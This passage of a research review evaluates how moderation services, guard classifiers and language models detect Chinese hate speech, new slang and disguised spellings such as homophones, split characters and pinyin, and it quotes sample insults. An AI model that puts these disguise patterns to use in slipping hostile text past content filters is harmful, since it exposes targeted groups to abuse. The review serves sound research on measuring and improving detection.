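Settings may also have affected the other services. Alibaba Cloud applies a default policy unless a customer chooses a stricter or looser one, according to its *Customize moderation policies*. Its *TextModeration* lists separate services for nicknames, chat and comments. Tencent Cloud's text-safety service looks for content such as pornographic and illegal material, and returns a suggested action along with risk labels, according to its guide, *文本内容安全服务*. A researcher has to convert that suggestion into "safe" or "unsafe", and the choice can change the detection rate. Cui and colleagues do not report which settings they used.

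The figures therefore describe the services as the researchers configured them. Perspective, Tencent and Aliyun's comment service all did worse on new words than on open hostility, so unfamiliar vocabulary probably caused some of their misses. But they also missed most of the open hostility, which better coverage of slang would not fix.

### How much searching helped

SeTox caught 455 unsafe sentences and Gemini 3 Flash caught 450. This lead is too small to show that SeTox is better, because SeTox's results varied by about seven correct answers out of 624 over three runs. Gemini might also have done better if it had been allowed to search. It is more impressive that SeTox, with seven billion parameters, matched a much newer commercial model.

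Most of the improvement came from training. Qwen2.5-7B caught 62.10% before training, 87.63% after training without a search tool, and 92.86% after training with one. The version without search had still learned from explanations that Qwen3-Max wrote using search results, and it gave wrong reasons for some correct labels. For example, 深井冰, literally "deep-well ice", sounds like 神经病, "mentally ill". The version without search correctly labeled a sentence containing the term unsafe, but its explanation was that the term mocked people for being emotionally cold.

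Part of the gain from training may come from learning the style of the test sentences rather than how to interpret slang. The test terms were apparently new to the trained model, since the 484 training terms and 490 test terms add up to the whole lexicon. But Qwen3-Max wrote the unsafe examples for both training and testing from the same instructions, so the trained model had already seen sentences in that style.

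Qwen3-Max was instructed to put all the hostility into the new term, but it didn't always succeed. One example, "I don't want to talk to an Android person like you", sounds hostile even to a reader who has never heard "Android" used as an insult. This probably helps explain why the untrained Qwen2.5-7B flagged 52% of the sentences whose terms it could not explain. But real posts often contain more clues than these short sentences do, so the test may be harder than moderation in that respect. Qwen3-Max itself failed to flag about 14% of the sentences it had written to be harmful.

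Relying on Google has drawbacks. The researchers used Google results to decide which terms were toxic, and SeTox also used Google to judge the sentences, which gave it an advantage it would not have if people had chosen the labels another way. Mainland China also blocks Google, so a platform there would need a different search engine, which might return different explanations.

The model must also pick out the right words to search for. SeTox's search term included the whole toxic expression about 91% of the time. In one error, it split a two-character dialect swearword and searched for the second character together with the next word. A term's meaning also doesn't determine the label on its own. In another sentence, SeTox identified the hostile sense of 小仙女 ("little fairy") but labelled the sentence non-toxic because the surrounding words sounded playful.

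Safe sentences are hardest to classify when they use a toxic term in its ordinary sense. SeTox correctly passed one published example, which mentioned Android without contempt, but Cui and colleagues do not report a separate false-alarm rate for such sentences. Of the five categories, derogatory attacks are the closest to hate speech, and Cui and colleagues report that these were the hardest to detect.

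A model could also learn a word's meaning from posts that use it. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write accurate definitions from such posts, using CHEER, a dataset that pairs Chinese buzzwords with definitions and users' posts. This approach could work before any website explains the term, though a platform would first have to notice that people were using the word in a new way.

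### How word lists and models age

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) explains that a fixed word list goes out of date, so it misses new insults and flags harmless text. False alarms are hard to avoid when an insult is also an everyday word. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) filtered more than 21,000 entries from nine word lists to find English words that gained a hostile meaning and kept a harmless one. They checked that the words appeared both in newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. Their final lexicon has only 19 terms, but it defines the harmless and hostile senses of each separately.

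Models learn from text collected up to a certain date, so they can become outdated too. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Fifteen of the models had a lower F1 score on hateful posts from 2022 than on those from 2017. GPT-4o's fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older associations between words and meanings.

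The smaller share of hateful posts in the 2022 data explains much of that fall, because F1 for the hateful class, like macro-F1, tends to drop as hateful posts become rarer. Judging by the scores of models that labelled nearly everything harmless, about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with about 30% in 2022. GPT-4o missed roughly a fifth of the hateful posts in both years, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 30% to 36%. Some smaller models did get worse at catching hate speech. FLAN-T5-xl, for example, missed about a quarter of the hateful posts in 2017 and a third in 2022.

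The second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolates the effect of new words better. It used 341 pairs of English sentences that were identical except that one contained an ordinary word and the other a new word with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models labelled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Research on Chinese slang lacks an equivalent test.

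Cui and colleagues think Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than GPT-4o (92% compared with 56%) because newer models know more recent words. That is probably part of the reason, but newer models have also improved in other ways. Qwen2.5-72B caught 77.50% of the unsafe sentences with new words, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, from the same generation, caught 62.10%. Model size therefore matters even when models are about equally up to date.

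### Metaphors that no list contains

A writer can also express hostility through a metaphor invented for a single post, so there is no established term to look up. In *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models on English statements, of which 150 were openly hateful, 150 were implicitly hateful and 150 expressed hatred through metaphor. One metaphor describes a rose garden where only white flowers may bloom, meaning a community for white people only. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, detected 54.6% of the metaphors, whereas every general-purpose model detected more than 70% of the openly hateful statements.

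In another test, the models took part in a conversation without being told to look for hate speech. GPT-4o refused to continue or gave a warning in 95% of cases when an openly hateful statement came first, but in only 43% when three metaphorical remarks preceded it. Claude 3 Opus's rate fell from 96% to 77%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the metaphors misled the models. But they did not test conversations that began with three harmless remarks instead, so the length of the conversation may explain some of the drop.

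The metaphors were also unusually difficult. A language model wrote them, and the annotators who confirmed that they were hateful could compare each one with the explicit statement it was based on. A reader without that statement might miss the meaning too. The tested models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Metaphors are probably a difficulty in both Chinese and English, as slang and allusion are.

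### Do current models still have trouble with slang?

*CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 3,001 Chinese buzzwords, 427 of them harmful. The models received each word alone and had to classify its usual online meaning as harmful or not. The table shows results with English instructions, with error rates calculated from the published F1 scores.

| Model | F1 for harmful words | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
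|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.66 | 37% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.61 | 26% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.59 | 31% | 11% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.54 | 57% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.53 | 52% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 56% | 6% |

These miss rates are much higher than the 8% for Gemini 3 Flash in the test by Cui and colleagues. The missing context probably explains much of the difference. A sentence can reveal contempt even when the model does not know the word, and it can show which of several meanings the writer intended. The choice of words may also matter, because Cui and colleagues kept only terms whose harmful use appeared in the top Google results.

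Some of the models' errors may come from their instructions. The annotators labelled a word harmful only if it attacked a person or group, while the models' instructions also mentioned "otherwise unsafe usage". A model could therefore reasonably flag a sexual euphemism that the annotators considered harmless. People disagreed about some words too. When three annotators independently relabelled 400 of them, their kappa was 0.69.

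A model could explain a term correctly and still mislabel it. GPT-5.5 correctly explained 4000+ as a disguised curse on somebody's family, but when asked only for a label, it called the term harmless, as did three of the other five models. A platform might get better results by asking for an explanation before the label, as SeTox does, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

The models made the most errors on words based on homophones and on figures of speech such as metaphor and irony. Another model scored their explanations from 0 to 5, and the average was about 3.3 for these two groups, compared with 4.2 for widely recognised slang. This fits the earlier evidence that models handle popular substitutions better than unusual ones.

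The best large models therefore now have little difficulty with established slang in a full sentence, but it remains a problem for older moderation services and small models without a search tool. Current models remain unreliable when a term has little context, as in a username or a one-word reply, or when its meaning depends on a pun or metaphor that few people have explained online.

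## Experiments across languages: can English data and multilingual models serve Chinese?

Developers who lack Chinese data can train a detector on posts in another language, use a model that already covers many languages, or translate Chinese posts into English before checking them. In two experiments, detectors trained only on English posts missed most of the hostile Chinese text. The best multilingual models do nearly as well in Chinese as in English, but mostly on sentences translated from English, which are unlikely to contain Chinese slang or disguised spellings.

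### Functional tests in Mandarin

A functional test is a set of short sentences that test one ability, such as recognising a threat. The writers decide in advance whether each sentence is hateful, so the results show which kinds of sentence a detector gets wrong. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) provides such tests for ten languages. The Mandarin part has 3,378 sentences in 25 tests.

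The Mandarin sentence 我和两个跨性别者住在一起 ("I live with two transgender people") is neutral, so it should be labelled "harmless". A detector that flags it is probably reacting to the name of the group, and on a platform it would stop people from mentioning transgender flatmates.

Röttger and colleagues tested XTC, a multilingual relative of BERT that they had fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Although XTC was not trained on labelled Chinese, its macro-F1 was highest in Mandarin, at 0.715, compared with 0.696 in Italian and 0.581 in Hindi. They found the Mandarin result surprising and suggested that the underlying model had been pretrained on more Mandarin than Hindi or Arabic. XTC is now of historical interest, but its Mandarin score is evidence against the idea that Chinese is exceptionally hard for any detector.

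XTC wrongly flagged 20% of the neutral Mandarin sentences about groups and 56% of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it. It also missed 48% of the implicit insults.

Disguised spelling caused less trouble. XTC caught 89% of the hateful sentences with homophones, 88% of those with split characters and 77% of those with pinyin, compared with an average of 83% on the 13 tests of undisguised hate. But the disguises often left much of the hostility visible. In 这些外国人就该闭上他们的犭句嘴, "these foreigners should shut their dog mouths", only 狗, "dog", is split, so a detector can still use the name of the group and the demand that its members shut up.

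### The same tests in Singapore

*SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) adapts the tests to Singapore. Its Mandarin sentences reuse templates from Multilingual HateCheck but name groups relevant in Singapore. Other sentences are in Malay, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. Ng and colleagues fine-tuned five models on English posts alone, then the same five on a mixture of English, Malay and Chinese posts, with the Chinese posts taken from COLD. The table gives average error rates.

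| Training data | Mandarin: miss rate | Mandarin: false-alarm rate | Singlish: miss rate | Singlish: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 94% | 0.4% | 72% | 5% |
| English, Chinese and Malay | 36% | 38% | 55% | 16% |

After training on English alone, the models classified nearly every Mandarin sentence as harmless. One of the five often gave no usable answer, but excluding it could raise the share of hateful sentences caught from 6% to at most 7.5%. Training on the mixed data greatly reduced the miss rate but produced many false alarms. Two models, Mistral and SeaLLM, flagged every Mandarin sentence that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it, though they correctly passed 44% and 29% of such sentences in Singlish. COLD may be part of the reason, since Deng and colleagues found that a detector trained on it flagged most of the texts that oppose prejudice.

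The Singlish tests include misspellings, such as swapped or missing letters, so they allow a rough comparison of disguised spelling in the two languages. The next table shows the share of hateful sentences that the three stronger models caught after mixed training, averaged across the relevant tests.

| Model | Mandarin, plain | Mandarin, disguised | Singlish, plain | Singlish, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
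| Mistral | 96% | 73% | 80% | 75% |
| SeaLLM | 88% | 69% | 74% | 73% |
| LLaMA2 | 85% | 59% | 53% | 45% |

Disguises lowered these models' scores by 19 to 26 points in Mandarin, but by only 1 to 8 points in Singlish. This is some of the most direct evidence that Chinese disguises are harder for software than English ones, but it is weak because the disguised sentences are not altered copies of the plain ones. The disguises also differ in strength, since swapping two letters leaves most of a word intact, while a homophone replaces a whole character. Disguises did not lower XTC's detection rate on largely the same Mandarin templates, so their effect depends heavily on the model.

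*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) ran the Singapore tests on newer models without fine-tuning them. OpenAI's o3 had an F1 of 83.3 in Mandarin and 83.1 in Singlish. Google's Gemini scored 74.8 and 79.9, and DeepSeek scored 67.4 and 77.0. Across all 12 models, Singlish scores were on average 3.6 points higher than Mandarin scores.

Ng and colleagues then fine-tuned nine of these models on labelled posts. Seven got worse in Mandarin and seven got better in Singlish, which widened the average gap between the two from 3 points to 14. The same models were tested on the same sentences before and after, so the training must have caused this. Ng and colleagues suggest the reason is that COLD has too few disguised spellings. Other possible reasons are that COLD counts insults to individuals as offensive, whereas the tests count them as not hateful, and that the training data had twice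 as many English posts as Chinese ones.

### Training on English or Korean posts

In *Cross-Cultural Transfer Learning for Chinese Offensive Language Detection*, Zhou, Cabello and colleagues (2023) tested more directly how well data in other languages can substitute for Chinese data. They trained models on COLD, on the Korean offensive language dataset KOLD, or on English tweets labelled for hate speech against women and immigrants. They also trained models on COLD combined with each of the other two datasets. They evaluated all the models on COLD's test set.

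Zhou and colleagues machine-translated the Chinese and Korean posts into English and repeated the experiment with English models to check whether language was the obstacle. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100) for offensive text for the largest model in each experiment. The error rates are estimates based on the published F1 and accuracy.

| Training data | F1, original languages | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1, all in English |
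|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 79.1 | 13% | 21% | 78.2 |
| Chinese and Korean | 79.8 | 13% | 21% | 78.7 |
| Chinese and English | 79.4 | 13% | 21% | 78.2 |
| Korean | 63.5 | 44% | 14% | 65.6 |
| English | 28.9 | 81% | 7% | 26.7 |

Adding foreign data to a full Chinese dataset improved results by less than one point. English data alone was almost useless, even when the test posts were also in English. The detector's errors therefore came mainly from what the posts were about and how annotators had labelled them, not from the language.

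Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to culture, and some of the errors fit that explanation. The English-trained detector did worst on regional hostility, which it would not have learned to recognise from its training tweets about women and immigrants. But the English labels cover only hate speech, while COLD's cover offensive language in general. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the English-trained detector needed harsher language before it flagged a post. KOLD's labels are closer to COLD's, which could explain the better Korean result without cultural similarity. An English dataset of offensive language on the same topics as COLD would have been a fairer test.

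Zhou and colleagues also looked for similar Chinese and Korean sentences with opposite labels. In COLD, "What is wrong with black people opposing discrimination against black people?" is labelled harmless. Its closest match in KOLD, a question about whether racism has disappeared now that America has had a black president, is labelled offensive. They take such pairs as signs of cultural difference. But the Chinese writer is defending people who oppose racism, while the Korean writer seems to doubt that racism still exists, so annotators from the same culture could reasonably have labelled the two sentences differently.

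English data was more useful when combined with a small amount of Chinese. With up to 50 Chinese examples, training first on English posts made the detector worse, while training first on Korean posts helped. With 50 to 500 examples, both clearly helped, and with more than 500 the benefit shrank. Scores rose quickly with the first Chinese examples and more slowly afterwards. A team starting from nothing would therefore do better to label a few hundred Chinese posts than to collect more English ones.

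### One method applied to three languages

Using the same method in each language removes one source of difference between scores. *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewriting toxic text, trained separate detectors of the same design on HateXplain for English, STATE ToxiCN for Mandarin and K-HATERS for Korean. Each detector marks the harmful words, rates how strong they are and labels the type of group attacked. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for the version based on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT.

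| Task | English | Mandarin | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking harmful words | 78.4 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| Judging their strength | 68.2 | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| Naming the type of group | 60.2 | 59.5 | 54.7 |

Chinese scored six points below English on one task, ten points above it on another and about the same on the third, so results from a single task could mislead readers about which language is harder.

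The tasks were also less alike than their names suggest. The English detector labelled words or parts of words, while the Chinese and Korean detectors labelled single characters. STATE ToxiCN records whether an attack is hateful, not how strong it is, so "strength" probably meant something different in Chinese. Park and colleagues attribute the differences to the labelling schemes and other properties of the datasets, and use the scores only to check that the detectors work.

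### Safety classifiers with separate English and Chinese scores

Safety classifiers, or guard models, check users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. They cover many harms besides hate speech, such as instructions for crimes, so their scores are only indirect evidence about hate speech detection. They are useful here because developers often test them on the same material in several languages.

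The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives separate English and Chinese results for its own models and several competitors. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts. WildGuardTest contains harmful and harmless requests, which the Qwen team machine-translated into Chinese. RTP-LX is a multilingual set of toxic prompts, so it is more relevant to hate speech.

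| Model | WildGuardTest: English → Chinese | RTP-LX: English → Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict setting | 88.9 → 88.0 | 92.1 → 90.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 88.1 → 87.2 | 91.2 → 89.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.2 → 49.2 | 75.8 → 72.9 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 76.4 → 70.3 | 50.0 → 47.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 88.9 → 82.0 | 93.9 → 80.6 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 81.6 → 60.7 | 95.4 → 77.4 |

Every model scored lower in Chinese than in English, by 1 to 21 points. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, both trained on many languages, had the two smallest drops on each test. NemoGuard, built mainly for English, had the best English score on RTP-LX but was 12 points behind PolyGuard in Chinese. A platform therefore cannot use English scores to choose a detector for Chinese.

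Qwen3Guard may have had an advantage on the translated test because the Qwen team used its own translation software for both the Chinese test and the multilingual training data. PolyGuard's equally small loss suggests this was not the main reason for the result.

The same report shows how misleading an overall average can be. LlamaGuard3 averaged 79.4 on the English prompts and 45.6 on the Chinese ones, a gap of 34 points, but the gap was only six or seven points on the two sets of prompts included in both averages. Most of the remaining gap comes from tests that appear in only one of the averages. The English average includes two tests on which LlamaGuard3 scored 99 or more, while the Chinese average includes the Qwen team's own test of politically sensitive topics, on which LlamaGuard3 scored 19.8.

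Translated tests remain a problem for newer classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) was tested on two multilingual collections, both translated from English. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.89 on multilingual prompts and warns that models often fail to flag unsafe prompts in languages other than English. Translated prompts can test whether a model understands ordinary Chinese, but they are unlikely to include an insult such as 默, which depends on the character's structure.

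*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation by having language models write about 51,000 examples directly in each language, based on local AI regulations. This should capture more local expressions, but it makes scores harder to compare across languages, because both the rules and the words differ. Zhao and colleagues also discarded examples unless at least four of five language models agreed on the label, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

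Local data can also make up for a smaller model. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a lightweight classifier built for Singapore that beat the next-best system by 8 to 25% on Chinese, Malay and Singlish. The other systems included commercial moderation services and models from Meta.

### Translating posts into English first

Translating posts into English would let a platform use its English detector for every language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta, tested this on human-written posts in 17 languages, not including Chinese. Translating first beat the best available classifier in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on data from the same source as the test, but in only three of seven languages when one had.

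Translation helped most in languages with a lot of text on the web and good translation software. Chinese has both, so the method should work reasonably well on plainly worded posts. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports this, since F1 fell by only about one point when they translated COLD into English for both training and testing. But their English detector was trained on translated Chinese posts. A detector trained on ordinary English tweets still missed most of the offensive posts after translation, so labeled Chinese posts are still needed.

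Disguised words are a greater risk, because translation discards the sounds and shapes that a detector could use to recover them. The post containing 默 translates literally as "silence, I really hate it", which looks harmless in English. Translation software might turn 贺楠仁, the disguised form of "people from Henan", into a person's name, losing the target. A translator that recognised the disguise could restore the intended word and make detection easier, but *Translate, then Detect* did not test Chinese disguises.

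Slang can lose its meaning even when translated correctly. 井盖 translates to "manhole cover", but an English detector has no basis for connecting that phrase with people from Henan. *Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (2024) gives the example of 咸家富贵, roughly a wish for a family to be rich, whose meaning changes with context. A translator has to choose one meaning before the post reaches the detector.

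Some language models also refuse to translate toxic text. The Meta researchers reduced refusals by training a Llama model further on translation, but this made detection less accurate in languages with little data. A platform could limit these risks by checking both the original post and its translation, and sending any posts the model refuses to translate to a moderator.

### Why a lower Chinese score proves little

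The same detector can score differently on two datasets because of what the labels mean, how researchers chose the posts and what share of them is hateful. Human agreement varies too. In Multilingual HateCheck, most annotators disagreed with the expert's label for 11% of the Mandarin sentences, 21% of the French and less than 1% of the Italian. Röttger and colleagues found that most disagreements came from annotators not following the instructions, so the figures reflect the annotators' work more than the languages. They also warn that the sentences are not literal translations, so scores in different languages are not strictly comparable.

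A better comparison would use matched sentences and the same labelling rules:

1. Bilingual writers compose pairs of sentences with the same meaning, half of them starting from Chinese and half from English. The pairs cover the same groups and kinds of attack, and include harmless sentences that look similar to the hateful ones.
2. The same bilingual annotators label both versions using one definition. Researchers publish the agreement for each language and set aside pairs whose labels differ.
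3. Writers disguise the same words in both versions, in harmless sentences as well as hateful ones. Native readers check that the disguises are equally easy to understand.
4. Researchers test several models, first without fine-tuning and then after training on equal numbers of matched examples. They report miss rates and false-alarm rates for every version.

The plain sentences would show how well each model handles the two languages when the content is the same. The additional errors on disguised sentences would show whether writers can evade detection more easily with Chinese spelling than with English spelling. Slang and allusions without a close equivalent in the other language would need a separate test, since forcing them into matched pairs would remove what makes them difficult.

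Even this design would not show whether Chinese is inherently harder, because most large models were trained on far more English than Chinese. Researchers could address that by training small models from scratch on equal amounts of text in each language. Platforms need that answer less, since they have to use existing models, and the matched sentences would be enough to test those.

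## Observation of moderation services and rules in use

A platform could use matched sentences to compare the available detectors before choosing one. Perspective, the free service that many publishers and researchers have used to score toxicity, will not be an option from January 2027 because Google is closing it.

### The end of Perspective

A website sends a comment to Jigsaw's Perspective service and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for narrower categories such as threats, insults and attacks on identity. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists Chinese among the 18 languages Perspective supports. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another one. Jigsaw is ending the service, it says, because AI has advanced and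 there is less demand for a separate tool.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It identifies 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with labelled data, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 used it to filter language models' training text.

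Researchers will be unable to repeat these measurements after Perspective closes. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare a new detector with those scores, but they can't use them to score new posts.

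In losing Perspective, Chinese moderation loses a common reference point more than a good detector. When Cui and colleagues tested Perspective, it missed most of the openly hostile Chinese sentences and nearly all the unsafe sentences that contained new words.

Perspective's scores were also hard to compare across languages. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that German text was rated as more toxic than text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Neither example involves Chinese, but both show the risk of using one cut-off for every language. A platform that removed every comment scoring above 0.7 would delete the English insult and keep the Hindi one. Because Jigsaw documented little about who labelled the training data, outsiders could measure such differences but not explain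 them.

The alternatives to Perspective also have gaps. Detoxify, the most widely used open-source replacement, covers seven languages, not including Chinese. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind it may change while its name stays the same. Models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harmful text, so two platforms using the same model may be measuring different things. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures. They recommend downloadable models with clear version numbers, and human labels where possible. They also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more about it than competitors did about their own services, so the amount of criticism doesn't prove that Perspective was worse.

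### A benchmark built from a platform's records

Jigsaw chose Perspective's definition of toxicity itself, whereas Chinese platforms have to apply categories that come partly from the law. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Harm-Bench*, tested how well models recognise such categories. They used violation records from the internal database of one of China's largest social platforms, which they do not name. The benchmark has five kinds of violation (gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud and illicit advertising) and a sixth category for text that breaks no rule. They built it in four steps:

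1. They collected about 15,000 records for each kind of violation and removed duplicates.
2. Software sorted the texts in each category into 100 groups of similar texts, and the researchers took 20 from each group.
3. An annotator checked each text against its category. If the text belonged there but no written rule described it, the annotator added a rule or changed an existing one.
4. The researchers drew 1,000 confirmed texts for each category, 6,000 in all.

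The abusive texts are real posts that a platform acted on, which makes them better evidence of moderation in practice than sentences written for a test. But violation records leave out disguised abuse that got past both the platform's software and its users, so the benchmark cannot show how much the platform missed. One annotator checked each category, so there is also no measure of agreement between annotators.

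The harmless texts are less realistic because they come from Alpaca-Chinese, a collection of answers used to train chatbots, rather than from the platform. A model can probably tell a chatbot's answer from a gambling advertisement by style alone, so the benchmark is a poor measure of how often a detector would flag harmless posts by ordinary users, such as jokes, arguments or complaints about discrimination.

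The table gives F1 scores for some of the models, without and with the annotators' written rules. For the fine-tuned model, "without" means GPT-4o wrote its training texts without seeing the rules.

| Model | Abuse | Average of all six categories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.71 → 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 0.84 → 0.82 | 0.71 → 0.74 |
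| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.63 → 0.72 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.41 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.57 → 0.77 |

Abuse was among the easier categories for most models. Fraud and illicit advertising were harder, so the models did better on hostile language than they did on average.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the rules improved performance, but the rules hardly helped models detect abuse. Across the eight large prompted models, the rules raised F1 by an average of 0.19 for illicit advertising and by less than 0.01 for abuse. The content of the rules probably explains the difference. The rules for advertising and gambling list particular schemes and code words, such as 加拿大28 ("Canada 28"), an online betting game. The two rules for abuse describe kinds of attack in general terms and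 list no insults. A model's training already covers what an insult is, but may not cover the use of a country's name to refer to a betting game. A list of current hostile slang might therefore help more than a longer definition of abuse, though Liu and colleagues did not test such a list.

Training on disguised text had a similarly uneven effect. When GPT-4o's training examples included homophones, lookalikes, pinyin and emoji, the fine-tuned models' average scores rose by 0.01 to 0.05, but their scores for abuse changed by between −0.03 and +0.01. Perhaps fewer of the abusive posts contained disguises, or their wording made them recognizable anyway.

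All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer moderation services and models on five public Chinese datasets. On average, the systems missed 52% to 60% of the toxic posts, depending on the dataset.

### How far "abuse" matches hate speech

The abuse category is called 谩骂引战 in Chinese, roughly "insults and picking fights". Its first rule covers personal attacks, including insults disguised with pinyin or homophones. Its second covers content that stigmatises groups or stirs up hostility between them, and mentions gender, class, region, occupation and clan. Most of what researchers call hate speech would fall under the second rule, but posts that break either rule receive the same label. A high score for abuse could therefore come mostly from recognising insults to individuals.

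The second rule is broader than most research definitions in some ways. It covers hostility between social classes and between occupations, so a post attacking landlords or doctors as a group could break it. It also mentions regional discrimination, which most English datasets omit. It does not list race, religion, disability or sexual orientation, but its wording could cover other groups. Because the rule refers to worsening social conflict, a moderator may have to judge a post's effect on public order as well as its treatment of the group.

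Some hate speech may be labelled as pornography rather than abuse, because the rules for pornography include sexualised descriptions of women and words that degrade them. Since each text has only one label, a sexist post could count as pornography in this benchmark and as hate speech in SWSR or ToxiCN. To study hate speech with this benchmark, a researcher would have to relabel the abusive texts and probably some of the pornographic ones.

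China's rules on cyberbullying also define the problem differently than hate speech researchers do. Four government bodies issued the rules in June 2024, and they took effect on 1 August, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues New Regulations to Combat Cyber Violence* (2024). China Daily's *Regulation to target online insults, rumors* (2024) describes them as covering illegal or harmful content targeting individuals, including insults, rumours and discrimination, so it matters whether a post singles out a person. "People from Henan are thieves" is a clear case of hate speech in ToxiCN, but it names no individual. Other rules may still forbid it, and it would count as abuse under the benchmark annotators' rule on regional discrimination.

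A company that buys a moderation service should ask what each label means. A service that follows Chinese legal categories may correctly flag a personal insult as abuse, but a hate speech researcher would count that as a false alarm. This would lower the service's score without showing that it handles Chinese poorly.

### Campaigns against irregular spelling

Chinese regulators and platforms also restrict the way people write, whether or not the message is hostile. In July 2022, Weibo announced a crackdown on homophones and "misspelled" words to stop the spread of harmful information, according to a report quoted in *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction* on the linguistics blog Language Log. The newspaper Haixia Dushi Bao (2023) reports that Douyin and Bilibili published similar requirements that month. The platforms promised more checks and better models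 for recognising keywords.

In October 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the Ministry of Education began a campaign to standardise online language. Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation* reproduces the official notice. The campaign mainly targeted distorted sounds, shapes and meanings, invented slang and obscure expressions, and focused on prominent places such as lists of trending topics, home pages and recommended posts. The two bodies also told local authorities to make reporting easier and to remove irregular or uncivil language, with particular attention to protecting children.

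These targets closely match the disguises that researchers study, but the campaign had a different purpose. The notice puts "irregular" language together with "uncivil" language and does not mention attacks on ethnic, regional or other groups. It could cover a harmless pun on a trending list, and an attack on a group might not count as irregular if it is spelled plainly. According to Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on 'unauthorized' use of language*, experts saw the campaign as an attempt to curb young users' slang and abbreviations.

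Many of those users objected. China Digital Times, a website that follows Chinese censorship, reports that a Weibo post about the campaign drew a large number of comments, many of which blamed government censors and large platforms. These comments fit the argument that filters encourage disguised spelling, though people who comment on such a post are not a representative sample of users.

The campaign's name, "Clear and Bright", echoes a broader set of rules, the *Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem*, in force since March 2020. These rules apply to all online content in mainland China, and their stated aim is a clear and bright online space that promotes socialist core values. That aim can include protecting particular groups from hostility, but the rules do not define it in those terms.

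China's revised language law took effect on 1 January 2026. Xinhua's *China revises law on standard spoken, written Chinese language* (2025) presents it as a way to regulate language online, but the text is narrower than a ban on irregular spelling. *Law on the Standard Spoken and Written Chinese Language (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) compares the old law, the draft and the final version side by side. Article 15 now requires online programmes, games and similar publications to use standard Mandarin and standard characters as their basic language. Article 17 covers technology products and the websites and apps that the government runs or that provide public services. Neither article mentions posts by ordinary users. The penalties for breaking these requirements start with an order to correct the problem, followed by a warning or public criticism for those who refuse.

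None of these documents shows whether official pressure reduced disguised hate speech. The regulator was still campaigning against distorted spelling more than two years after the platforms had promised to deal with it, which suggests the practice survived. To measure the effect, a platform would have to count the same expressions before and after it began blocking them, and look for new spellings that replaced them.

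### What platforms have to disclose

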